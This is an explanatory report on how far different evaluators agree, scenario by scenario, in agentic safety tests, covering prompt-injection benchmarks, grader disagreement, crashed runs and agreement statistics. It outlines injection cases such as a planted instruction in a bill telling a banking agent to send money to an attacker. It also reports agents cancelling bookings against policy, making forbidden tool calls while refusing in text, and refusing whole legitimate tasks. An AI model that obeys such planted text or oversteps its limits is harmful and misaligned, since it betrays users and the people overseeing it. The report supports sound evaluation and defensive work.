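# Agreement between evaluators on scenario-level outcomes of agentic safety tests

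## What it means for two evaluators to agree on a scenario

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test the safety of agents by putting them in staged situations where something can go wrong, usually because an attacker has planted an instruction, and counting how often it does. They mostly report the result as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found a lack of universally comparable measures beyond ASR. Agreement between evaluators concerns the individual outcomes behind that percentage, specifically whether two parties who test the same agent find that the same attacks work.

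Suppose two evaluators test the same agent on the same 100 scenarios, and each reports an ASR of 72%. They may have anywhere from 44 to 72 successful attacks in common. The overlap is 72 if the same attacks succeeded for both. It is 44 if all 28 attacks that failed for the first evaluator succeeded for the second, because only the second evaluator's other 44 successes (72 − 28) were also successes for the first.

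If one evaluator finds *a* successes and the other finds *b* among the same *n* scenarios, they share at least *a* + *b* − *n* successes (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Two evaluators who each report a 72% success rate must therefore share successes on at least 44% of the scenarios, but two who each report 10% may have no successes in common.

If the two evaluators each count 72 successes in 100 scenarios but share only 44 of them, they disagree on the other 56 scenarios and do not agree on a single failed attack. The totals don't show this because, when two rates are equal, each scenario that only the first evaluator counts as a success is offset by one that only the second does. A large overlap can also arise by chance. Two evaluators who each picked 72 scenarios at random would share about 52, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic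 called Cohen's kappa.

### From a scenario to a verdict

A scenario is one test case, consisting of a task, an environment, usually an attack, and a rule for what counts as a harmful outcome. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used set of scenarios for testing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while it works. In its simulated bank, one user task is to pay the bill in a text file, and one attacker goal is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The framework pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 scenarios, and the four environments together give 629. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used the framework for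 its own tests, calls such a pair the "fundamental unit" of the evaluation.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file. An attacker has put an instruction in the bill to transfer money to the attacker's account first. The agent either ignores this instruction and pays the bill, or calls the bank's transfer tool with the attacker's account number. The model inside the agent is the target model, the one whose safety is being tested. The trajectory is the record of the whole run, with its instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and final state.

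A grader then labels the run, and the label is the verdict. The grader may be a person, a language model or code. AgentDojo uses code, a function that inspects the state of the bank after the run and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model here because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the grader. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the same checks as a way to avoid unreliable language-model grading.

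The evaluator is the person, team or organisation that runs the test and reports the result. Many papers use "evaluator" for what this report calls a grader. Other terms vary too, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a scenario a "task" and one run of it a "trial".

Even in the banking example, two evaluators could record opposite results for the same ordinary behaviour without either misreading it. Suppose the agent notices the planted message and refuses to do anything, including paying the bill. AgentDojo's measure of attacks counts this as a failed attack, because the attacker got no money. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by a network of government AI institutes that took some of its tasks from AgentDojo but graded them by a different table. Under that table, the agent fails if it partially carries out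 the planted instruction or if it refuses the legitimate task outright, as this agent does.

One more distinction affects every number that follows. A scenario is not a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that most researchers run the agent exactly once per task, which lets a single run stand for the scenario. Other tests repeat. *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark for robots, illustrates the gap: *VLA-RISK* has 296 scenarios but 3,784 episodes, nearly thirteen for each scenario on average. (A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions, so its trajectories hold camera frames and arm movements where a software agent's hold tool calls.)

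An evaluator who runs each scenario many times needs a rule for turning the results into one verdict, and the choice of rule can change the attack success rate (ASR) substantially. CAISI tested five attack goals against an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The average ASR was 57% when counting single attempts and 80% when counting any success in 25 attempts. The model is old, but the difference between these two rules applies to every agent whose behaviour varies between runs.

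### Four comparisons that look alike

Researchers produce pairs of verdicts in several ways. Each way yields a table with two columns of successes and failures, and a match between the columns can be called "agreement", but what that agreement measures depends on how the verdicts were produced.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading: two graders label the same trajectories | Target model, scenarios, runs | Grader | Different rules for harm, or grading errors |
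| Repetition: one evaluator runs its own test again | Everything the evaluator controls | Chance | How stable each outcome is |
| Independent testing: two evaluators run the same scenarios on the same model | Scenarios, target model | Grader, chance, set-up | Whether a finding survives a change of evaluator |
| Model comparison: one evaluator tests two models | Scenarios, grader, set-up | Target model, chance | Whether the models share weaknesses |

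Only independent testing measures agreement between evaluators in the full sense. Re-grading and repetition each isolate a part of it.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 customer-service conversations in which an agent could change airline or retail records, and graded each in several ways. One grader compared the final database with a correct answer, and another, a language model, read the conversation. They agreed on 56.2% of the conversations. The language model repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but it was judging something different from the database check. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The language model passed the conversation, which was polite and smooth, while the database check failed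 it. These were ordinary service requests without an attacker, so the 56.2% is not an estimate for attack tests, but the same kind of disagreement can arise in any test where one grader reads the conversation and another checks the final state.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, put the dependence on the grader into the definition of the rate itself:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

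Here *xᵢ* is the *i*-th of *N* attacks, *M(xᵢ)* is the target model's response, and *E* is the grader, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Changing only *E* may change the attack success rate. The paper tests this on three chat models with Garak, an automated attack tool, by comparing Garak's built-in graders, which mostly match patterns in the text, with a language model used as the grader. The two kinds of grader disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. Agent trajectories are more complex than chat responses and give graders more to disagree about.

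A comparison that involves several organisations can still be a re-grading of the same runs. In the fraud and data-leakage part of the international exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests, and institutes from Australia, Japan and Korea checked its labels on the English tasks, so everyone looked at the same runs. Even so, Seah and colleagues report cases where one annotator saw harm in a trajectory and another did not, and the two language-model graders' verdicts differed from the human verdict on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

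When an evaluator repeats a scenario and grades it by the same standards, any difference in the result comes from chance. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different tool call, which changes the rest of the run. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero does not reliably prevent this. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared two configurations that were identical up to the end of the first attempt. At temperature zero, their first-attempt results still differed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 tasks whose results varied between repeats ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. Both studies measure whether agents can do a job, not whether attackers can subvert them, and the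 figures for attacks may well differ. Whatever the exact figure, an evaluator has little reason to expect closer agreement with a colleague than with their own repeated results.

Independent testing adds a third source of disagreement, the set-up, which is everything around the target model that an evaluator chooses, such as the agent software, prompts, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts and version of the environment. Set-ups can differ even when evaluators share a benchmark. For example, CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's default scenarios before using them, so an evaluator using the original files would be running different versions of the scenarios.

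The effects of grader, chance and set-up can also offset each other. An attack might succeed in one evaluator's run and narrowly fail in the other's, but the second evaluator's stricter grader might count the near miss as a success, so the verdicts match. High agreement can therefore be partly luck, and a team that wants to know why two tests agree or disagree has to separate these effects.

The cybersecurity part of the international exercise comes closest to a public case of independent testing. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two hacking benchmarks on the same two models, with a common baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the same two tools. Each institute then changed different settings. The purpose was to learn which settings affect success rates, and the tasks measured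 hacking ability, so the exercise does not measure scenario-level agreement on safety. No published study appears to compare two organisations' verdicts on the same agent scenario by scenario. For now, estimates of such agreement have to rely on re-grading and repetition.

Model comparison is the exception, and the easiest to mistake for agreement between evaluators, because it uses the same scenarios and statistics. F41LUR3-F1R57's *VLA Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Analysis* reports the same ASR of 72.4% for two small language models, but identical verdicts on only 10 of 31 scenarios. Such disagreement mainly reflects differences between the models, though noisy grading and chance can increase it. Outside agent safety, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly found that classification models that are equally good overall can give different answers on individual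 cases, with the disagreement concentrated on particular cases. Model comparison is the useful one for a company about to swap one model for another at the same ASR, because low agreement means that the swap would trade one set of weaknesses for another.

### Who needs agreement on each scenario

A developer needs evaluators to agree on which attacks succeeded, because each successful attack is something to fix. In the worst case of the opening example, 28 of the 72 attacks on one evaluator's list of successful attacks failed in the other's test, and 28 that succeeded in the other's test are missing from the list. Outcomes that vary between runs also make fixes harder to check. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which check that an agent still handles everything it used to handle and which it should pass nearly every time. If an attack succeeds before a patch and fails after it, the developer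 wants to credit the patch, but the outcome might have changed without it.

Scenarios also differ in how much harm a successful attack would do. The five attacker goals behind CAISI's 57% figure ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious script. Two evaluators could both report 57% even if the script attack was among the most successful in one evaluation and among the least successful in the other. A developer with time to fix only one problem would then choose differently depending on which report arrived first.

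A deployer with a single use case cares about fewer scenarios, but cares more about each one. A bank that wants an agent to pay bills cares about the 144 banking scenarios in AgentDojo, or perhaps only a dozen of them. The other 485 concern office work, travel bookings and chat messages. Two evaluators can agree closely across all 629 scenarios and still disagree on that dozen.

Matching attack success rates can mislead an auditor into thinking that a developer's claim has been confirmed. Suppose a developer claims that its agent resists 28 named attacks out of 100, and the auditor repeats the test and also finds that 72% of attacks succeed. If only 44 attacks succeeded in both tests, the auditor's other 28 successes are the 28 attacks that the developer listed as resisted, which refutes the claim even though the rates match.

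Many readers don't need evaluators to agree on individual scenarios. Someone who ranks ten models on one benchmark, follows a yearly trend or asks whether a defence lowers the ASR from 72% to 20% needs a stable rate that is measured the same way each time. The scenarios that make up that rate matter little to them. Their risk is in comparing rates from different evaluators, because two graders' opposite errors may cancel on one model but not on the next.

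## Making two tests comparable

Two evaluators' verdicts on a scenario are worth comparing only if both evaluators tested the same attack on the same agent and judged the result by the same rule. It makes sense to check that the scenarios match before checking the set-up, because using the same temperature doesn't make the verdicts comparable if the scenarios differ.

### The same scenarios, in the same versions

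Evaluators usually identify a scenario by a benchmark name and a number, but a scenario can keep its number after someone edits it, as CAISI's repaired AgentDojo scenarios did. Comparing hashes is safer. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes whenever they do. Hashes can also identify the environment, which evaluators often distribute as a container image, a packaged copy of the operating system and software that the agent will use. An image's own hash, called a digest, always identifies the same image, while a label such as "latest" may point to a different one next year.

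Few benchmark papers give this information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. The two reports had used different agent software, and the maintainers of the official version had since changed its version labels.

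One auditor then scored twelve benchmark papers in a single pass, eight on agents and four on older question-and-answer or coding tests. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it disclosed each of five items: the benchmark's identity, the agent software and environment, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest for its environment, and seven scored only 0.5 for the benchmark's identity, mostly because they did not state the version and subset precisely. By the audit paper's own estimate, another auditor might change two or three scores. The audit covers the papers that introduced these benchmarks, most of which measure capability, so it doesn't show how well later safety evaluators document their own tests.

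Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that running a large agent benchmark in full can cost thousands of dollars per model, which gives evaluators a good reason to run only part of it. Agreement can then be calculated only on the scenarios that both evaluators ran. If one ran all 629 AgentDojo scenarios and the other ran 200, their agreement on those 200 is weak evidence of how often they would agree on the remaining 429, unless the 200 were a random sample.

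### The same definition of success

Two evaluators counting "harmful behaviour" can look for it in different parts of the trajectory. GAP, a benchmark for agents that use tools, labels both the agent's written response and its tool calls. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-analysed GAP's public records and found 4,855 runs with a safe written response. In 1,002 of these (20.6%), the agent also made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those 1,002 it refused the request in writing. An evaluator who grades the text would record all 1,002 runs as safe, while one who grades the tool calls would record them as harmful.

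Masters and colleagues also measured how much scores change when the same outputs are scored under different rules. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the difference was 0.6 percentage points. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, it was 16.9 points, enough to reverse the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, the same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. They conclude that scores depend more on the scoring rule as tasks become more complex. This is plausible, but they compared only a handful of benchmarks, chosen because each already had at least two public scoring rules.

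The MLE-bench result resembles a common problem in safety tests, which is deciding whether partial success counts as success. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction far enough to look up the attacker's account but never sends the money. One evaluator may count only completed transfers as successful attacks, while another counts any step towards a transfer. An analyst can later apply the same dividing line to both sets of results, but only if the evaluators keep their original grades (full compliance, partial compliance, refusal of the whole task, attack ignored) rather than just "success" and "failure". Refusals need a separate grade because AgentDojo and the international joint exercise, as described earlier, treat an agent that refuses everything in opposite ways.

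Tests with the same benchmark name and settings can still use different definitions. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages were scoring different things. On multiple-choice questions, for example, one compared the model's probabilities for each full answer, while another compared its probabilities for the letters A to D. These are text benchmarks, but two packages that both report an "attack success rate" for agents could differ in a similar way. Evaluators can check for this by running each other's graders on a few stored trajectories before comparing anything else.

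### Runs that crash, time out or give up

Some runs never reach a clear end because the agent's software crashes, the time limit expires, or a tool stops responding. How an evaluator handles these runs can change the ASR even when everyone agrees about what happened.

Suppose two evaluators have the same 100 trajectories, one per scenario. The attack succeeded in 36 runs and failed in 44, and the other 20 crashed or timed out before any harm occurred. The first evaluator drops the 20 unfinished runs, and the second counts them as safe.

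| Rule for the 20 unfinished runs | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 36 / 80 | 45% |
| Count them as safe | 36 / 100 | 36% |

The evaluators agree on all 80 scenarios for which both have a verdict, even though their rates differ by nine points. In the example that opened this report, the evaluators disagreed despite having equal rates. In general, if a share *u* of the runs is unfinished, dropping the unfinished runs gives an ASR 1/(1 − *u*) times as high as counting them as safe. With *u* = 0.2, it is 1.25 times as high.

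The choice of rule can also change which agent looks safer. Suppose a second agent never crashes and falls for 40 of the 100 attacks. It is safer than the first agent under the first evaluator's rule (40% against 45%) but less safe under the second's (40% against 36%).

Unfinished runs should not all be scored the same way. If the software crashed before the agent read the planted instruction, counting the run as safe credits the agent with resisting an attack it never faced. If the time limit expired after the agent had sent money to the attacker, the attack succeeded. An evaluator should therefore first check whether harm had already occurred, then give the remaining unfinished runs a separate label rather than count them as "success" or "failure". Dropping those runs may bias the sample, because a planted instruction can send an agent into a loop that ends in a timeout.

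Readers can rarely make this check from published scores. In April 2026 Masters and colleagues inspected the code of 50 popular repositories that run benchmarks or train models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. The audit lists 51 entries because one repository handles failures differently in two of its tests. In 11 entries, the code absorbed serious failures into the score without flagging them. In 31 it dropped failures with no visible count, and in 9 it logged them, but not beside the score.

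Repositories differ in which runs they count. AgentBench calculates accuracy only over runs that ended without an error. VisualWebArena drops a task if its code cannot parse the language-model grader's answer, while promptfoo records a failed test in the same situation. The official SWE-bench code counts a container timeout as a failed task but drops a task if the agent submitted an empty solution. Masters and colleagues traced a container timeout through four codebases that handle SWE-bench tasks. One would report no successes in *N* tasks, two would report none in *N* − 1, and the fourth might retry the task and report a success.

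The audit also lists 37 cases in which reporting rules could change a result, 22 concerning task success and the rest cost or timing. Only five compare two rules on exactly the same output or record. Another 13 compare separate runs or reports of the same model on the same work, so they may include differences in behaviour as well as in reporting. The remaining 19 are metrics that share a name but follow different conventions, or contrasts within a single tool. The list shows that such differences are widespread but not how large they usually are, least of all in safety tests, which make up little of the sample.

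Public results on SWE-bench Verified show how much the treatment of missing submissions can affect a comparison. Of two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o, SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 problems and Agentless submitted nothing on 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures and by 13.3 points when only submitted solutions counted, so the counting rule accounted for 2.3 points of the gap. The rule for which tasks count can also vary within one report. In the fraud and data-leakage part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues define the pass rate over all tasks, but when they compare graders, they exclude the tasks that humans could not assess.

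Bugs in the environment are harder to notice than crashes because the run may end normally. The cybersecurity part of the exercise used InterCode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles, and the institutes searched its transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable". They found signs of environment problems in 40% of failed attempts by one model (Model F) and 13% by the other (Model E). Both models failed all ten attempts at one puzzle, and a transcript showed the agent trying to download a file that the test environment could not reach, although it opened normally in a web browser. In another puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to that mistake.

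A keyword search finds signs of trouble but doesn't identify their causes, and according to the report, the affected puzzles could still be solved by other routes. Bugs like these make an agent look worse at hacking, but in a prompt-injection test they would often make it look safer, because an agent that cannot open the poisoned file cannot obey the instruction inside it. If only one evaluator's environment has the bug, the two evaluators will disagree about that scenario for a reason unrelated to the agent.

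### The same number of attempts

Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised CAISI's average attack success rate from 57% to 80%, and the effect on a single scenario can be larger. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time will probably fail for an evaluator who tries it once, but an evaluator who tries it 25 times and counts any success has a 72% chance of recording one. The two would probably disagree even though the agent was equally vulnerable in both tests.

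In the joint exercise, ten attempts under the same settings produced both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 InterCode puzzles for Model E and 45 for Model F. An analyst can still compare an evaluator who made ten attempts with one who made a single attempt by using one of the ten, chosen in advance, such as the first. An analyst who chose after seeing the results could raise or lower the measured agreement.

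Evaluators also need to agree on what counts as an attempt. If the software restarts a crashed run, the agent gets another chance that the records may not show. An attacker who rewrites a failed attack before trying again is running a different test from one who repeats the same text, even if both stop after 25 attempts.

### The same model and set-up

A model's name may not identify the exact version tested. Companies can redirect a name such as "gpt-4o" to a newer version, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask evaluators to publish the date of each run. Copies of a model with downloadable weights can also differ, because people often compress the weights to fit cheaper hardware. Li and colleagues compared compressed and less compressed copies of three small models under 54 matched conditions. The median difference in score was 1.7 points, but the largest was 20.7.

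The most direct evidence on the rest of the set-up comes from the UK-led cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, in which the institutes changed one kind of setting at a time. They used both InterCode and Cybench, a harder set of 40 hacking tasks.

| Setting | What the institutes compared | What happened to success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Fell at high temperatures for Model E; little change for Model F |
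| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | The baseline and two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | All tools, no Python tool, no Bash tool | No significant effect |

Two evaluators who both report "temperature 1.0" may be sampling quite differently if their other sampling settings differ. Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. (The report's closing list of findings attributes the decline to Model F, but its analysis consistently shows it for Model E.) The institutes suggest that Model F was less sensitive to temperature because its top-p and top-k settings restricted it to the more probable words at every temperature. Model E's settings did not.

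Removing a tool had little effect because the agents found ways around the change. The institutes took away direct access to Python or Bash but left both programs installed, so an agent could, for example, start Python from Bash. These workarounds used far more tokens. A list of an agent's tools can therefore understate what the agent can do, and in a safety test an evaluator might wrongly assume that the lack of a tool prevents the harm.

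These null results are less reassuring than they look because they concern average success rates, which can stay the same even when different tasks succeed. Seah and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals were wide and that they tested only two models.

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five settings together: the information given to the agent, its use of written reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of the model. That gave 432 configurations for each of four scientific tasks, in which the agent had to decide whether to use a specialist model and then operate it correctly. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it, so a test of the time limit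 alone could have found a benefit or none, depending on the other settings. Asking the agent to verify its answer barely changed how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed that considerably.

About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. These were capability tasks without attackers, and unfinished runs received no score. The study is good evidence that settings interact, but its ranking of the settings may not apply to safety tests. For example, an agent's susceptibility to a planted instruction could depend more on the warnings in its prompt than on its time limit.

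Li and colleagues found that such choices can also change which model appears safer. They tested three small models on five benchmarks, varying the prompt, the sampling, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. On XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared under some combination of settings. Five still appeared without the less standard settings that the study included on purpose. The models only answered text questions.

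Some agent tests use another language model to play the user, answering questions or pressing the agent to continue. If one evaluator's simulated user gives up after a refusal and the other's keeps insisting, the agent faces different scenarios under the same identifier. Evaluators should match the simulated user's model version, instructions and sampling settings as they would the agent's, and do the same for any tool whose responses come from a language model. In the joint exercise, the fraud and data-leakage team replaced such tools with hand-written code because the model-generated responses varied.

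### What joint tests publish

Even if two tests match perfectly, outsiders can't compare their outcomes scenario by scenario when the evaluators publish only totals. One chart in the cybersecurity report shows, for each model, whether each of the ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode puzzles succeeded, and marks the attempts with signs of an environment bug. Another shows Model E's average score on each puzzle at the lowest and highest temperatures. Neither chart separates the results by institute, so a reader can't calculate the agreement between the UK and Australian institutes. If each institute kept its own baseline results, publishing them separately would make that possible, at least for hacking ability.

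The design of other joint tests rules out the comparison. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published findings from an exercise in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Such an exercise gives each model a second evaluator, but it produces two verdicts on the same scenario only if both companies also run the same tests on the same model.

There is no public table for a single agent with a row for each attempt at each scenario and a column for each organisation's verdicts. Such a table would also need to mark unfinished runs and identify the versions of the scenarios, graders and set-up. Without it, nobody outside the organisations can tell whether two evaluators really disagreed or only counted crashes differently.

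Masters and colleagues propose the rollout card, a format that could hold most of this. (A rollout is a run.) A card stores the record of each run, including the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses and any failures. It also includes the scoring rule and a list of the runs and fields that the score left out. A second evaluator could then apply a different rule to the same runs, as in the GAP re-analysis, without rerunning the agent. The team has released 21 example cards made from benchmark data, along with software for producing cards.

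A card can't stop an evaluator from choosing a flattering score or withholding runs, though it makes declared omissions visible. Safety evaluators may also have good reason not to publish attacks that still work. The format allows redacted records, and scenario identifiers, attempt numbers and verdicts would be enough to calculate agreement without revealing the attacks.

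## Calculating agreement from two sets of outcomes

When two evaluators each have one verdict on the same scenarios, every scenario belongs in one of four cells.

| | Success for the second evaluator | Failure for the second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Success for the first evaluator | *both* | *first only* |
| Failure for the first evaluator | *second only* | *neither* |

The common agreement statistics are all calculated from these four counts. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to agreement on the more common outcome, which matters most when nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail.

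### Raw agreement, kappa and positive agreement

Raw agreement is the share of the *n* scenarios on which the verdicts match:

*P*ₒ = (*both* + *neither*) / *n*

Percent agreement, the share of scenarios on which two evaluators give the same verdict, is easy to understand, but it can be high even when their verdicts are unrelated. If each evaluator records a success on 95% of scenarios, unrelated verdicts would still match about 90% of the time.

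Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the evaluators' attack success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their verdicts are unrelated, both record a success on a share *p*₁*p*₂ of the scenarios and both record a failure on a share (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Adding these gives the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

*P*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

"Chance" here means that one evaluator's verdict on a scenario gives no information about the other's. Kappa is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is often easier to work with. If two evaluators each have a 72% ASR, their expected agreement is 0.72² + 0.28² = 59.7%, so by chance they would disagree on about 40 of 100 scenarios. If they disagree on 20, kappa is about 0.5.

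Positive agreement leaves out the attacks that failed for both evaluators:

positive agreement = 2 × *both* / (2 × *both* + *first only* + *second only*)

Positive agreement is the same calculation as the F1 score. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, describes using F1 to compare the passages marked by two annotators. Here, one evaluator's list of successful attacks serves as the prediction and the other's as the answer key, and swapping them doesn't change the score. Negative agreement is the same calculation for failed attacks, with *neither* in place of *both*.

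The table below applies these formulas to 100 scenarios with 72 successes for each evaluator.

| Succeeded for both | Succeeded for only one | Failed for both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 56 | 0 | 44% | −0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 52 | 40 | 8 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 66 | 12 | 22 | 88% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

With 44 shared successes, the evaluators disagree more often than they would if their verdicts were unrelated, so kappa is negative. With 52, kappa is almost exactly zero, but positive agreement is 0.72, which would look respectable in a report. This value equals the attack success rate because, if the second evaluator finds that 72% of all attacks succeed, it will also find that about 72% of the first evaluator's successes succeed, even if the two sets of verdicts are unrelated. Positive agreement therefore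 needs to be reported with the baseline expected from unrelated verdicts, which is 2*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂) when the evaluators' success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, differ.

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two evaluators report the same success rate, because any difference between the rates forces some disagreement. If one evaluator reports 72% and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 60 successes per 100 scenarios, and kappa cannot exceed 0.74. A kappa of 0.70 would then mean that the evaluators agree almost as much as their rates allow.

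Readers often interpret kappa on Landis and Koch's scale, where 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted these divisions were arbitrary. On this scale the 0.70 in the last row is substantial agreement, though each evaluator's list lacks six attacks that worked for the other.

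### Why a test for equal rates does not help

An analyst with paired verdicts may reach for McNemar's test, the standard test of whether two success rates measured on the same cases differ. Its statistic is

χ² = (*first only* − *second only*)² / (*first only* + *second only*)

The statistic doesn't use the cells where the evaluators agree. In all three rows above, *first only* equals *second only*, so the statistic is zero and the test finds no difference between the evaluators, whether they disagree on 12 scenarios or on 56.

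The test can also give a significant result when agreement is good. Suppose the first evaluator records 72 successes, and the second records the same 72 plus ten more. Raw agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.72, both slightly better than in the best row of the table. But all ten disagreements are in the same direction, so the statistic is 10 and the p-value is about 0.002.

McNemar's test is still worth running after the agreement statistics because it can show that one evaluator is consistently stricter than the other. Random variation between runs would rarely produce such a one-sided pattern, so it suggests a difference in rules or set-up. But a non-significant result is not evidence that the two evaluators found the same attacks.

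### When few attacks succeed

Suppose two evaluators run the same 500 scenarios against a well-defended agent. Each records 10 successful attacks, 5 of them in the same scenarios. Raw agreement is 98%, because 485 attacks failed for both. Kappa is 0.49 and positive agreement is 0.50. A developer who receives only one report would fix half of the weaknesses listed in the other.

Now suppose they share none of their successes. Raw agreement falls only to 96%, which is the lowest it can be when each has 10 successes. Kappa falls to −0.02 and positive agreement to zero.

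At low attack success rates (ASRs), kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal because evaluators are very unlikely to share a rare success by chance. At a 72% ASR, the two can differ widely, as the chance-level row of the table showed. A few scenarios can also change both measures substantially. In the 500-scenario example, where each evaluator recorded 10 successes, sharing 6 of them instead of 5 would raise positive agreement from 0.50 to 0.60.

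*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. It is a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, for example by deleting files that nobody asked them to delete. A language model grades four of its eleven measures of misbehaviour. To check this grading, three people labelled 200 runs, and the team compared the majority label with the verdicts of three language models. Because the people and the models graded the same runs, the comparison shows how the agreement statistics behave but not how well two independent tests would agree.

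On 98% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human majority about "environment integrity", which an agent violates by making unnecessary changes to its working environment, such as installing packages. Kappa was −0.01. Both figures were the same for "resource exhaustion", which means wasting computing resources, for example by repeating a command that keeps failing. Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero and negative kappas largely to the rarity of violations, which pushes chance agreement close to 1 and "mechanically" deflates kappa despite high raw agreement.

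Kappa is negative only if *both* × *neither* is smaller than *first only* × *second only*. With 98% agreement on 200 runs, there are four disagreements, so *first only* × *second only* can be at most 2 × 2 = 4. Even one shared violation would make *both* × *neither* equal to 1 × 195 = 195, so Claude and the human majority had no violation in common on either measure. Assuming that the team calculated both statistics from the same 200 majority labels, and allowing for rounding, only one set of counts fits all the published figures for each measure.

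| Measure | Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Violations found by the grader | Violations found by the humans | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment integrity | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment integrity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment integrity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Resource exhaustion | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
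| Resource exhaustion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Resource exhaustion | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 105 | 3 | 2 |

(The agreement figures and kappas are published. The last three columns are inferred from them.)

The rarity of violations partly explains the low kappas. With only one or three human-labelled violations, no statistic can measure how well a grader detects them, and these kappas are useless as estimates of the graders' general quality. But there was almost no agreement on violations, so the low kappas are not misleading on that point. The explanation also does not fit DeepSeek, whose raw agreement was only 48% and 74%.

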